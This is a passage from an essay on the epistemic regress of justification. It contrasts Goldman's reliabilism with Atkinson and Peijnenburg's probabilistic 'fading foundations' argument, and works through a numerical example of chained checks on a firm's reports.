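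Goldman's reliabilism offers a more direct answer, because a reliable check can justify the analyst's belief even if she hasn't proved the check reliable. The regress then arises only when somebody asks her to show that she is justified. That is still a serious demand for a firm that must defend its decisions to clients.

Probability theory makes the demand easier to meet. In *Fading Foundations* (2017), which Morandín-Ahuerma cites, David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg argue that in a long chain of probabilistic support, more distant reasons matter less. Suppose a report is 98 per cent likely to be right if the check on it was sound and 90 per cent likely if it was not. Suppose also that the soundness of that check depends on a second check with the same probabilities, and the second on a third in the same way. The report is then 97.83 per cent likely to be right if the third check was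 sound and 97.78 per cent likely if it was not. The firm could reasonably stop before the third check, because knowing whether that check was sound would hardly change how much it should trust the report.

This works because the report was likely to be right even without a sound check. The third check would matter a great deal if an unsound check left the report only 30 per cent likely to be right, and the same held at each later link. The report would then be 96 per cent likely to be right if the third check was sound and 64 per cent if it was not. The calculation also assumes the figures for each link are correct, but the firm has to estimate them by comparing some reports with the accounts, and a sceptic can question that comparison too.
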